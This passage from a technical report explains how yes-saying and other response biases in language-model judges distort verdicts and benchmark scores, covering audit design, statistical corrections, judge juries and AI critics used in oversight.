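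The case for dropping reversed items is weaker for model judges. When a survey includes reversed items, errors from misreading them end up in the final scores. A developer can use only the positive form in production and keep the reversed form for testing. A misread reversal then never affects a real verdict, though it can still distort the test's estimate of the judge's lean.

### Split ballots and paired tests

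Surveys use split ballots, which give each wording to a different group, because people remember what they have just been asked. Van Sonderen and colleagues cite research in which some respondents assumed that their answer to the first item also covered similar items after it. A tester can avoid this with a model by presenting each wording in a separate session, and can then compare the model's two verdicts on the same answer.

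A paired test, which puts both wordings to the judge for every answer, is much more precise than a split ballot, which uses each wording on a different half of the answers. In a split ballot, one half may happen to contain more good answers than the other. Suppose a judge contradicts itself on 11% of items and leans 2.5 points towards yes. A paired test on 500 items takes 1,000 requests and has a 95% margin of error on the lean of about 1.4 points. A split ballot with 1,000 requests would have a margin of about 3.1 points, too wide to detect the lean. It would need about 4,600 requests to match the paired test.

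Random assignment is still useful for live traffic. If a judge decides whether to block a message, asking it about every message twice doubles the cost and may delay the reply. The developer can instead use each wording on a random half of the messages and compare the blocking rates.

Split ballots also suit judges that keep earlier verdicts in view, such as an agent that grades a batch of answers in one session. Verdicts within a session may influence one another, which is the problem split ballots solve in people, so the tester should use only one wording in each session. Using both wordings in the same session does not remove the bias either, as Meyer and colleagues found with questionnaires.

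### Neutral questions with two options

A neutral question offers two verdicts instead of yes and no, such as "Is this answer correct or incorrect?" A preference for the word "yes" can no longer affect the verdict, but a preference for the first option can. The tester should ask half of the questions in each order, or ask every question in both. These steps would not remove a preference for the word "correct" or a tendency to approve.

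*JudgeSense*, which tests 25 judges on 880 items, shows why the order of the texts matters. In the first version of the benchmark, the right text always came first when a judge had to choose between two, so a judge that always answered "A" got a perfect score. The current version presents each pair in both orders, so the same judge gets 50%. Most of the real judges were close to balanced. The median rate of choosing the first text was 51.8% on one task and 50.4% on the other.

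Some judges may be much less balanced. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models 50 times, for each of 29 tasks, which of two responses was better. GPT-4o-mini preferred response A on 72% of the tasks, which Yagubyan interprets as a bias towards the first position. The other results don't fit this interpretation well. The order was random, so a judge with a steady preference for one response should have split its verdicts between the two positions, yet on many tasks the verdict hardly varied. "A" may therefore have referred to a particular response regardless of its position, and the 72% could reflect the quality of the responses labelled A.

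### An audit in seven steps

A developer can test a judge for yes-saying as follows:

1. Write a positive and a reversed form, and check that their yes answers really contradict each other.
2. Collect answers like those the judge will see, half of them right and half wrong.
3. Repeat each prompt at least once without changing it.
4. Run the two forms in separate sessions.
5. Compute the flip rate and the lean.
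6. Test whether chance could explain the lean.
7. Decide which wording to use and what to do with contradictory verdicts.

The first step needs the most care because, for Claude Opus 4.7, changing "incorrect" to "not correct" and "invalid" to "not valid" in the problems of Hasan and colleagues would move the measured lean by 28 points. A person should answer both forms of a small sample of items before the judge does, and the tester should rewrite any pair to which that person gives contradictory answers.

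Balancing right and wrong answers also evens out differences in difficulty. Van Sonderen and colleagues point out that "I am tired" is an easier item for a tired person than for a fit one. Similarly, "Is it incorrect?" may be easier for a judge when the answer is incorrect.

Suppose a tester audits a judge with 250 right and 250 wrong answers and gets these results:

| Verdicts under the two forms | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
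|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted under both | 215 | 30 | 245 |
| Rejected under both | 16 | 184 | 200 |
| Yes to both questions | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| No to both questions | 9 | 6 | 15 |

The formulas given earlier for counting contradictory pairs yield:

- flip rate = (40 + 15) / 500 = 11%
- lean = (40 − 15) / (2 × 500) = 2.5 points towards yes

If the judge had no lean, a contradictory pair would be as likely to be yes-yes as no-no. The 55 pairs would then resemble 55 coin tosses, and McNemar's test, a standard test for matched pairs, compares the result with that expectation:

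z = (40 − 15) / √(40 + 15) ≈ 3.4

Chance alone would produce a value this far from zero in about one audit in a thousand, so the judge very probably leans towards yes. The test assumes the items are independent, so if several answers come from the same question, the tester should resample whole questions to estimate the margin of error.

The number of items needed depends on the smallest lean that would matter. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the tester needs roughly

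N = 2 × flip rate / lean²

with both rates written as fractions. With a flip rate of 11%, about 350 items are enough for a lean of 2.5 points, but a lean of 1 point requires about 2,200. The tester should choose this threshold before seeing any results. The *JudgeSense* researchers chose theirs after the first judge's results were in, and acknowledge that this weakens it.

The known labels add information that the lean does not. In the example, the judge gives 83.0% correct verdicts with the positive form and 87.6% with the reversed form, so it evidently interprets the reversal correctly. It accepts 24.0% of the wrong answers with the positive form, compared with 14.4% with the reversed form. The lean is only 2.5 points, but most of the contradictions here involve wrong answers.

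### Disagreement without any change in wording

Judges also give different verdicts when the prompt stays the same. In Yagubyan's experiment, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same task. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to match that of all 50 runs with 95% probability. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most probable output, reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

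*JudgeSense* handles this by giving the judge each wording twice and subtracting the judge's agreement with itself on the same wording from its agreement across different wordings. In terms of flip rates, if repeating the positive form changes 3% of the verdicts in the example and repeating the reversed form changes 5%, the average is 4%, which leaves 7 points of the 11% for the change of wording.

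The subtraction has a drawback that a little algebra makes clear. Let p be the chance that a judge accepts a particular answer under the positive form, and q the chance that it accepts the answer under the reversed form. Then:

- chance of contradiction across the two forms = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
- average chance of contradiction on repeating one form = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)
- difference = (p − q)²

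Suppose a judge accepts every answer with a probability of 90% under one form and 60% under the other. It contradicts itself 42% of the time across forms and, on average, 33% of the time when the same form is repeated. Subtracting the second rate from the first attributes only 9 points to the change of wording. A second judge has no random variation and switches from accepting to rejecting 30% of the answers, so the same subtraction attributes all 30 points to the wording. Both judges' acceptance rates fall by 30 points, but this measure makes the noisier judge look more stable.

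Real judges show the same problem. When DeepSeek V4 Flash rated how well summaries hold together, in one set of runs it agreed with itself on 62.8% of items across wordings and 63.0% when the same wording was repeated. The difference of 0.2 points doesn't show that the judge is stable, because it changed more than a third of its ratings even when the wording stayed the same. *JudgeSense* therefore does not interpret results where agreement on repetition is below 90%, which excludes 11 of its 98 combinations of judge and task.

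Random variation can also come from the software around the model. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that judged items in batches of fifty, its agreement with itself when items were repeated fell from 99.8% to 68.4% on the same task. The apparent loss from rewording fell from 20.6 points to 12.4. Developers should therefore audit a judge in the system that will run it.

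The lean needs no such subtraction, because random variation makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The lean's expected value is the average of (p − q) / 2, which is 15 points for both imaginary judges. A useful report would give the lean, the flip rate across forms and the flip rate on repetition.

### The withdrawn version of JudgeSense

The researchers withdrew the first version of *JudgeSense* after reviewers found serious faults. It contained only 75 items, which the researchers had written into the program's code but described as taken from existing benchmarks. One of its factual accuracy prompts also asked whether a response contained errors and told the judge to answer "no" if it was accurate, while the other prompts used "yes".

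The program compared yes and no answers without recoding those to the reversed prompt. A judge that correctly answered yes to the ordinary prompt and no to the reversed one counted as contradicting itself, which inflated every judge's flip rate. All the judges had nearly the same flip rate, which was a clue to the error. Judges differ in how well they handle a reversal, so a rate that hardly varies between them suggests a fault in the prompts or the scoring.

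The researchers discarded the figure and rebuilt the benchmark without reversed prompts. They argue that reversed prompts test comprehension, whereas they wanted to test whether prompts with the same meaning get the same verdict. As a result, the current *JudgeSense* cannot measure a lean toward yes. A judge that always says yes would be perfectly consistent on the accuracy task but only 50% accurate.

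The new version compares prompts such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" A program checks that both prompts allow the same answers and that "yes" never stands for opposite conclusions, but it cannot check whether the prompts require the same judgement. The researchers had models check this, but rejected the unanimous result because the models had seen the code that produced the prompts. They published all the prompts so readers can compare them.

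### Asking which answer is worse

Some researchers have used a reversed question to improve verdicts rather than test them. Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, asked judges which of two answers was worse instead of which was better. They used JudgeBench, whose answer pairs each contain one objectively better answer, and ran every pair in both orders. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge was right both times. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

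| Judge and source of the answers | "Which is better?" | "Which is worse?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers by GPT-4o | 61.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answers by GPT-4o | 60.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, answers by GPT-4o | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.2% | 44.1% |

All the differences favour the reversed question, but the evidence is weak. The set written by GPT-4o contains 350 pairs, so the largest gain is 21 more correct verdicts. On the 270 pairs written by Claude, the gains are two and five verdicts. Song and colleagues report no significance tests. They also report a six-point gain for Gemini on Claude's pairs, but no whole number of correct verdicts out of 270 produces either of Gemini's percentages. Both percentages are possible with 350 pairs, so they may belong to the GPT-4o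 set.

The better scores may come from ruling out ties rather than from the word "worse". The reversed prompt allows only two verdicts, that A is worse or that B is worse. The scoring rule counts ties as errors, which suggests that the original prompt allowed them. If so, ruling them out would raise the score even without reversing the question.

This method cannot correct yes-saying either, because neither question takes a yes-or-no answer. Song and colleagues do not report how often a judge named the same answer as both better and worse, the equivalent of a flip rate. Asking both questions and keeping only consistent choices would be closer to Ahn and Yin's method, which combined direct and reversed prompts.

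### Having the model reword the question

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, built the second wording into the way the model answers. The model works through four requests:

1. Answer the original question.
2. Rewrite the question with the opposite framing.
3. Write a short guideline for answering both versions fairly and consistently.
4. Revise the first answer in the light of the guideline.

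Lim and colleagues tested this on social stereotypes rather than on judging answers. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions in which a short scenario mentions two people from different groups and the model has to choose which of them has some good or bad quality. The scenarios they used do not contain enough information to tell, so the right answer is always "Unknown". Without correction, Llama 3.2 3B's bias score on questions about disability was −13 for positive questions and +28 for negative ones. Across eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method reduced the average gap between positive and negative questions by 92% and the average bias by 93%.

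A judge would probably gain less. Since the right answer was always "Unknown", a method that merely made the model more cautious would reduce both figures. The gains were also smaller on a test with free-form answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies more often to positively worded prompts, and the method only narrowed that gap from 3.1 points to 1.7.

Lim and colleagues also tested the steps separately on Llama 3.1 8B. Rewriting the question clearly helped for disability, where the gap fell from 3.4 points with only the guideline and revision to 0.2 points with all the steps. For race, the gap was 0.8 points either way, so revising the answer had already produced most of the reduction.

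The method takes four requests per item, twice as many as asking each form once. DeFrame also hides contradictions because it shows the model both wordings and lets it settle on one answer. A developer who uses it should still audit the complete system from outside, asking the positive and reversed questions separately to see whether the verdicts conflict.

### When the two forms disagree

A developer who runs both forms in production has to decide how to handle contradictory verdicts. The next table applies several policies to the 500 answers in the audit example, assuming that human reviewers are right 95% of the time.

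| Policy | Answers with a verdict | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the positive form | 500 | 83.0% |
| Use only the reversed form | 500 | 87.6% |
| Abstain when the forms disagree | 445 | 89.7% |
| Send disagreements to a reviewer | 500 | 90.3% |
| Reject when the forms disagree | 500 | 87.0% |
| Choose at random when the forms disagree | 500 | 85.3% |

A judge that can abstain scores better, partly because it skips difficult answers. The 55 answers without a verdict are unlikely to be typical, so a developer who leaves them out of a benchmark will get a score for an easier set of questions. A safety filter cannot abstain, because it must either block a message or let it through.

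Sending the disagreements to a person keeps every answer and gives the best accuracy, but it requires 55 reviews, which would take about four and a half hours at five minutes each. The reviewer would still miss the 46 errors on which the two forms agree. Checking a random sample of consistent verdicts as well would show how common such errors are.

Rejecting an answer whenever the forms disagree suits tasks where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. In the example, compared with using the positive form alone, it lowers the share of wrong answers accepted from 24% to 12% and the share of right answers accepted from 90% to 86%.

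When a judge is asked both whether an answer is correct and whether it is incorrect, averaging its yes-or-no verdicts leaves a tie whenever they disagree. Breaking ties at random gives an accuracy halfway between those of the two wordings. Averaging works better if the judge returns probabilities. If it gives "correct" a probability of 0.9 and "incorrect" a probability of 0.6, the second figure implies a 0.4 chance that the answer is correct, so the average is 0.65 and the judge can accept the answer. Averaging fails when a judge misreads the reversed wording, so the developer should first check that the judge is accurate with that wording alone.

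Of these policies, those that use a single form need one request per answer, and the rest need two. In the example, the reversed form alone is more accurate than averaging and uses half as many requests. Choosing the better wording after an audit may therefore be enough when the individual verdicts matter more than the overall rate.

Averaging is more clearly useful for estimating the share of answers that are right. In the example, the positive form accepts 57% of the answers and the reversed form accepts 52%. Their average is 54.5%, while the true share is 50%. Averaging removes the 2.5 points of the positive form's overestimate that are due to the lean, but the other 4.5 points come from errors that both wordings share, and correcting those requires answers with known labels.

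## What response bias does to model-graded scores

Developers usually report the share of answers that a judge accepts, and use it to compare systems or decide whether a new version is ready for release. They rarely act on single verdicts. Averaging the results from the two forms of the question removes only the judge's response bias from that share. Human labels can correct some of the remaining errors, but only under conditions that often don't hold in practice.

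### From error rates to a score

Let θ be a system's true accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. The judge accepts a share q1 of the right answers and, by mistake, a share 1 − q0 of the wrong ones, so on average it gives the system this score:

expected score = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers (q1 = 0.9) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (q0 = 0.7). A system that is right half the time scores 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.81 + 0.03 = 0.84. The judge overrates the weaker system and underrates the stronger one, which shrinks the true gap of 40 points to 24. The score matches true accuracy only for a system that is right 75% of the time.

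Rearranging the formula shows where the shrinkage comes from:

expected score = (1 − q0) + (q0 + q1 − 1)·θ

The factor q0 + q1 − 1, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Here it is 0.6, so it reduces 40 points to 24.

Yes-saying does not always change J. In the three-judge example, averaging over both forms lowered the yes-sayer's acceptance of right and wrong answers by 10 points each, so J stayed at 0.4. Its yes-saying had added 10 points to every system's score without changing the gaps between systems. This would not affect a ranking, but it could affect which systems reach a pass mark, because a system that is right half the time would score 60% instead of 50%. If yes-saying is stronger on wrong answers, as in the audit example, it also lowers J and narrows the gaps.

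### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for θ gives a correction:

corrected accuracy = (score + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, can recover the true share of correct answers from a judge's score. It subtracts the judge's false-positive rate, here 0.30, and divides by J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 0.6. A score of 0.60 becomes 0.30/0.6 = 0.5, and 0.84 becomes 0.54/0.6 = 0.9. Dividing by 0.6 also multiplies the sampling error by 1.67. With 1,000 answers and a score of 0.60, the 95% margin of error grows from 3.0 points to 5.1. If J were 0.2, the correction would make the margin five times as large.

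This assumes that the tester knows q1 and q0. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate them from a calibration set, which both people and the judge have labelled. The estimate of q1 is the share of the m1 right answers that the judge accepts, and the estimate of q0 is the share of the m0 wrong answers that it rejects. Their confidence interval combines the uncertainty from the n test answers with the uncertainty in both rates:

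variance = [score(1 − score)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, and about two of each to the test count, before applying the formula makes the interval more reliable in small samples. In simulations with the rates used here, the adjusted interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of θ.

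The number of labelled answers limits how small the margin can get. With 100 right and 100 wrong calibration answers, the margin in the example is about 10 points, and running the judge on a million test answers would reduce it only to about 9. If people instead labelled 200 of the system's own answers, the margin would be about 7 points without any judge. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be more than about 85% accurate to beat this direct use of the labels. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two replies, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. One calibration set can still serve many later tests of a judge's scores, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

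The formula with q1 and q0 allows the share of right answers to change between those tests, unlike a simpler correction that subtracts the judge's average overstatement on the calibration set. If 25% of the calibration answers are right, the judge in the example scores them at 0.45, which is 20 points too high. Subtracting 20 points from the later score of 0.60 gives 0.40, but the formula gives the true accuracy of 0.50.

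### A new wording needs new rates

The rates q1 and q0 depend on both the judge and its prompt. In Jin and Chen's code reviews, switching from the direct question to the full prompt lowered Mistral Small's q1 from 39.1% to 25.7% and barely changed its q0. If half of a system's functions are correct, the full prompt gives it a score of 15%. Correcting that score with the full prompt's rates recovers the true 50%, but using the direct question's rates gives 29%.

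Reversing the question can cause even larger errors. When the yes-sayer is the judge, a system that is right half the time scores 60% with the positive form and 40% with the reversed form. Someone who corrected the 40% score using the judge's rates from the positive form would conclude that the system is never right.

Prompts that are meant to be equivalent can also give different results. Yagubyan tried two such prompts on ten questions with two judges, running each prompt 20 times for each question and judge. In five of the 20 question-judge pairs, the response that the judge preferred in most runs differed between the two prompts.

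The rates can shift even when the judge's prompt stays fixed, because the judge may find some kinds of answer harder to assess. This matters for experiments on leading questions and pushback, which often use an automatic scorer to compare a model's responses to two prompts. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, shows how much the scorer can distort such a comparison:

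error in the reported difference = (false positives − false negatives under prompt A) − (false positives − false negatives under prompt B)

Each term is a share of all the responses to that prompt. Crayton asked six models about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, and counted unsupported claims about them. The scorer agreed with a reference rater on 92.4% of 288 responses. Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts, but with 48 responses per prompt, these differences were not statistically significant.

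Crayton then compared prompts on 300 matched cases. With the scorer, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised measured unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral request to reconsider. With the reference rater, the increase was 2.3 points and indistinguishable from zero. The reference rater was also a language model, so the disagreement is between two automatic raters, though a third model also gave 2.3. Two other comparisons kept their direction. Correcting one of them with separate rates for each prompt gave an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points, too wide to be useful.

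### When rankings reverse

If the rates are the same for every system and J is positive, the more accurate system has the higher expected score, so a biased judge can still rank systems well. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) found this in *Judging the Judges*, with models now several generations old. Mistral 7B agreed with human verdicts much less than the best judges did, but its ranking of nine systems on trivia questions had a 0.98 correlation with the human ranking.

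Thakur and colleagues described each judge by the probability that it gives the right verdict and the probability that it says "correct" in the remaining cases. In this model, the first probability equals J. For Llama 2 70B, the probabilities were 0.66 and 0.99, which imply that it accepted 99.7% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones. They call the second probability leniency, but it could include yes-saying because they asked the judges only whether answers were correct.

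Rankings can reverse when the rates differ between systems. Suppose system A is right 80% of the time and system B 75%, but B's wrong answers are more persuasive:

| | True accuracy | q1 | q0 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 76.0% |
| System B | 75% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 81.3% |

Correcting both scores with A's rates cannot restore the order, because it stretches all gaps by the same factor and would increase B's false lead from 5.3 points to 7.5. Self-preference could cause such a difference in rates, since a judge that is especially likely to accept its own errors has a lower q0 for its own answers.

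In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Estimate | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
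| Corrected with shared rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared rates made the wrong answer more extreme. The result matches the raw difference divided by Qwen's J of 0.38. Using separate rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be informative. PPI++, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, got the direction right but overstated the lead by 10 points. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, raw scores and shared rates gave the same wrong direction.

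Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values. A small difference does not guarantee that a shared correction is accurate. In mathematics, the intervals for that difference included zero and the systems were almost tied, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points with an interval that excluded zero.

Correction can improve a ranking when there are enough labels. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, using 100 random splits of the data into test and calibration sets. Raw verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash never reproduced the full human ranking, but the corrected scores did in 37% of splits. For GPT-4.1, correction reduced the share of splits with the right ranking from 86% to 46% when 10% of the data was used for calibration, because such a small set added too much noise. When 40% was used, correction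 raised the share from 61% to 75%.

### Judges that accept nearly everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested the lenient judges whose rates AICET reports. In the study, 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and then all 14 judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found 86.5% to 95.4% of it valid.

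Most judges had a q1 above 96% and a q0 below 25%. At exactly those rates, J is 0.21, so the true gap of about 9 points between the best and worst of the six models would be measured as less than 2 points. Plain accuracy hides this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

Majority voting did not help, because it amplifies whichever verdict each judge is more likely to give. If 14 judges each independently rejected invalid feedback 25% of the time, at least half of them would reject the same piece only about 4% of the time. The actual majority vote rejected 19.2%, because the judges tended to catch and miss the same faults. Every judge missed the same 26% or so of the invalid feedback, which no voting rule could recover, compared with 2% if their errors had been independent.

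A *minority veto* rejects feedback when at least four of the 14 judges reject it. It rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The table gives the largest error across the labelled models in the estimated share of valid feedback.

| Method | Largest error (points) |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, repaired data | 4.8 |
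| Minority veto, repaired data | 2.8 |
| Regression without labels | 15.8 |
| Regression with five labelled models | 1.2 |

The repairs concern the 9.7% of verdicts that were unusable, for example because the judge misquoted the feedback. The majority rule counted a missing verdict as a vote against the feedback, while the veto took effect only with four explicit rejections.

The veto's error was small partly because of the test material. At the veto's overall error rates, false acceptances and false rejections cancel when about 94% of the feedback is valid, and five of the six models were close to that figure. If the same rates held for a model with 70% valid feedback, its score under the veto would be 88%.

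The regression fits the score formula to the acceptance rates for all 196 pairings of a writer and a judge. It estimates 42 unknowns: the accuracy of 14 writers, and q1 and q0 for 14 judges. The method failed without labels because acceptance rates alone cannot show whether the writers are good or the judges lenient. With one labelled model, it matched the best voting rule. The 1.2 points for five labelled models is an average over six trials that each had only one model left to test, so it is not strictly comparable with the largest error over six models. Like Fiedler's shared correction, the method assumes that each judge has the same q1 and q0 for every writer.

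Jain and colleagues call the pattern "agreeableness", but they never tested it with the wording reversed. The judges always chose between "valid" and "invalid", in that order, and the worked example in the prompt began with a line of feedback marked "valid". The prompt also attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, which may have encouraged deference. The judges may have been lenient, or they may have favoured the word "valid" or the first option. The correction works in any of these cases, as long as the prompt stays the same.

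### Checklists that reject nearly everything

The grading criteria can matter more than the judge. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in reports on the security of 12 invented cloud systems, which gave them 24 correct and 48 flawed reports. Three Claude models judged the reports.

When asked only whether a report was correct, every judge passed every correct report. But Opus 5.5 also passed 75% of the reports that had left out a planted security problem, Haiku 5.5 passed 83% and Sonnet 5.5 passed all of them. With a checklist of six handwritten questions for each system, Sonnet caught every flaw and passed 96% of the correct reports. With a checklist of 12 questions written by Opus, Sonnet still caught every flaw but passed only 4% of the correct reports. Changing the judge moved the checklist figures by only a few points.

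This strictness came from the questions rather than from a bias toward answering no. Nearly all the generated questions that failed correct reports asked for something the task had not required, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access, so the judges were right to answer no.

The scoring rule made the problem worse, because a report passed only if the judge answered yes to every question. If false failures are independent, the chance that a correct report passes is the product of its chances on the individual questions. With ten questions that each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, that chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In a larger version of the experiment, this product was within two points of the actual pass rates. Allowing a single no raised the pass rate of one generated checklist from 5.6% to 69.4%.

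Multiplying the pass rates also magnifies bias, so a bias that is barely noticeable on one criterion can decide whether most good answers pass. On those ten questions, if a bias toward "yes" raised each pass rate from 95% to 98%, the overall rate would rise from 60% to 82%. If a bias toward "no" lowered each pass rate to 92%, the overall rate would fall to 43%.

Asgari and colleagues repeated the experiment on two collections with human labels. SummEdits tests whether summaries are consistent with a conversation, and RAGTruth tests whether answers and summaries are faithful to their sources. Each cell gives q1, then q0.

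| Prompt | SummEdits | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 91.1% / 76.0% | 80.6% / 88.1% |
| 3 questions | 86.3% / 77.4% | 77.5% / 92.5% |
| 6 questions | 79.5% / 80.8% | 55.6% / 96.2% |
| 10 questions | 76.7% / 83.6% | 41.2% / 95.0% |

On RAGTruth, J falls from 0.69 for the overall verdict to 0.36 for the ten-question checklist, so real differences between systems appear about half as large in the checklist's scores. On SummEdits, it falls only from 0.67 to 0.60. Combining the ten RAGTruth questions into one paragraph and asking for a single verdict restored q1 to 75%.

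A test set made up mostly of reports with planted flaws can hide such failures. One generated checklist passed only 5.6% of correct reports but caught 98.6% of flawed ones. It would be 89% accurate on a set in which 90% of the reports are flawed, but only 52% accurate on a balanced set. Its J is 0.04, so correcting its scores would multiply the sampling error by about 24.

Having a model review the checklist changed the rates again. After Opus revised the handwritten questions four times, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another. Any correction calculated before those revisions would be useless afterwards. Revising with labels worked better, and one revision based on 36 labelled reports raised a generated checklist's pass rate from 5.6% to over 80%. The figures come from small samples and judges from one company, but the differences are too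 large to be due to chance.

### Why a jury keeps a shared lean

Using several judges, or asking one judge several times, reduces only the errors that the votes do not share. If each of K votes has the same error variance and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, then:

variance of the average / variance of one vote = [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

Averaging five votes cuts the variance by 80% if their errors are independent, but by only 4% if the errors have a correlation of 0.95. These figures leave out any bias the votes share, which averaging does not reduce. If five judges each lean 10 points towards yes, so does their average. A majority vote can even increase the error. If each of five judges independently has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, the majority accepts it 68% of the time.

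Measured correlations between the errors in a model's repeated votes are high. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by sampling the same model repeatedly and asking which of two answers was better. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen 3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for models from the Chinese company MiniMax. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. The experiment did not measure yes-saying, because the juries chose between two answers, but the same arithmetic applies to any error that the votes share.

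*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives similar results for rubric grading. The median verdict of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points, although that judge was chosen using the same data, which favoured it. The language models also shared errors with Jev Noul, a decision model that does not write text. When Jev Noul was wrong on HealthBench, the three language models gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, about twice the baseline rate.

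When judges lean in opposite directions, averaging their scores can cancel out the leans. In the experiment by Hwang and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B leaned 2.4 points towards yes and GPT-5 leaned 1.4 points towards no, so their average would lean only 0.5 points towards yes. But the tester has to measure the leans first, and asking one judge both forms of the question cancels its lean without needing a second judge whose lean happens to offset it.

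Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that a ranking is right. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare nine systems on 4,000 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, showing each pair in both orders. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered two differently from the human votes. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each differed on six, and GPT-6 Luna differed on 15. A majority vote of all five judges differed on four, which was worse than the two best judges alone.

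The human votes showed a clear winner for 23 of the pairs of systems. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked that winner in 22 cases and made the same mistake in the other, so comparing their conclusions did not reveal the mistake. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's mistakes, but left a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs. More verdicts would not necessarily have helped, because for 16 of the pairs Luna failed to reproduce the human result reliably at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

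When Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna each chose a winner between two replies, all three disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of cases, compared with the 3.5% that independent errors would produce. Some of this excess may come from the voters, because each comparison had only one human vote. If that person preferred the worse reply, three good judges would all appear wrong.

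## What response bias does to AI critics in oversight

Language models now write more code and text than people can check. In many companies an AI critic reads the work first, and people then spend their time on the faults it reports. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods like this, which help people judge work they could not fully check alone. If the critic misses a fault, probably nobody else will look for it.

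A critic biased toward answering yes reports faults that don't exist when asked "Is there a fault?" and approves flawed work when asked "Is this acceptable?"

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a critic reads 10,000 outputs, of which 5% are flawed. The table compares three wordings of the critic's prompt, using invented rates. As before, q0 is the share of flawed outputs that the critic rejects and q1 is the share of sound outputs that it accepts.

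| Wording | q0 | q1 | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.90 | 0.90 | 450 | 50 | 950 | 32% |
| Fault-seeking | 0.95 | 0.70 | 475 | 25 | 2,850 | 14% |
| Approval-seeking | 0.60 | 0.98 | 300 | 200 | 190 | 61% |

If π is the share of flawed outputs, the last column is:

share of alarms that are right = π·q0 / [π·q0 + (1 − π)(1 − q1)]

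With the neutral wording, the critic correctly judges 90% of sound outputs and 90% of flawed ones, yet two thirds of its alarms are false because sound outputs outnumber flawed ones by 19 to 1. On a test set in which half the outputs were flawed, 90% of the same critic's alarms would be right.

The number of false alarms per extra fault caught also rises as the wording shifts toward fault-seeking. Moving from the approval-seeking to the neutral wording adds about five false alarms for every extra fault caught, and moving from the neutral to the fault-seeking wording adds 76.

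### CriticGPT

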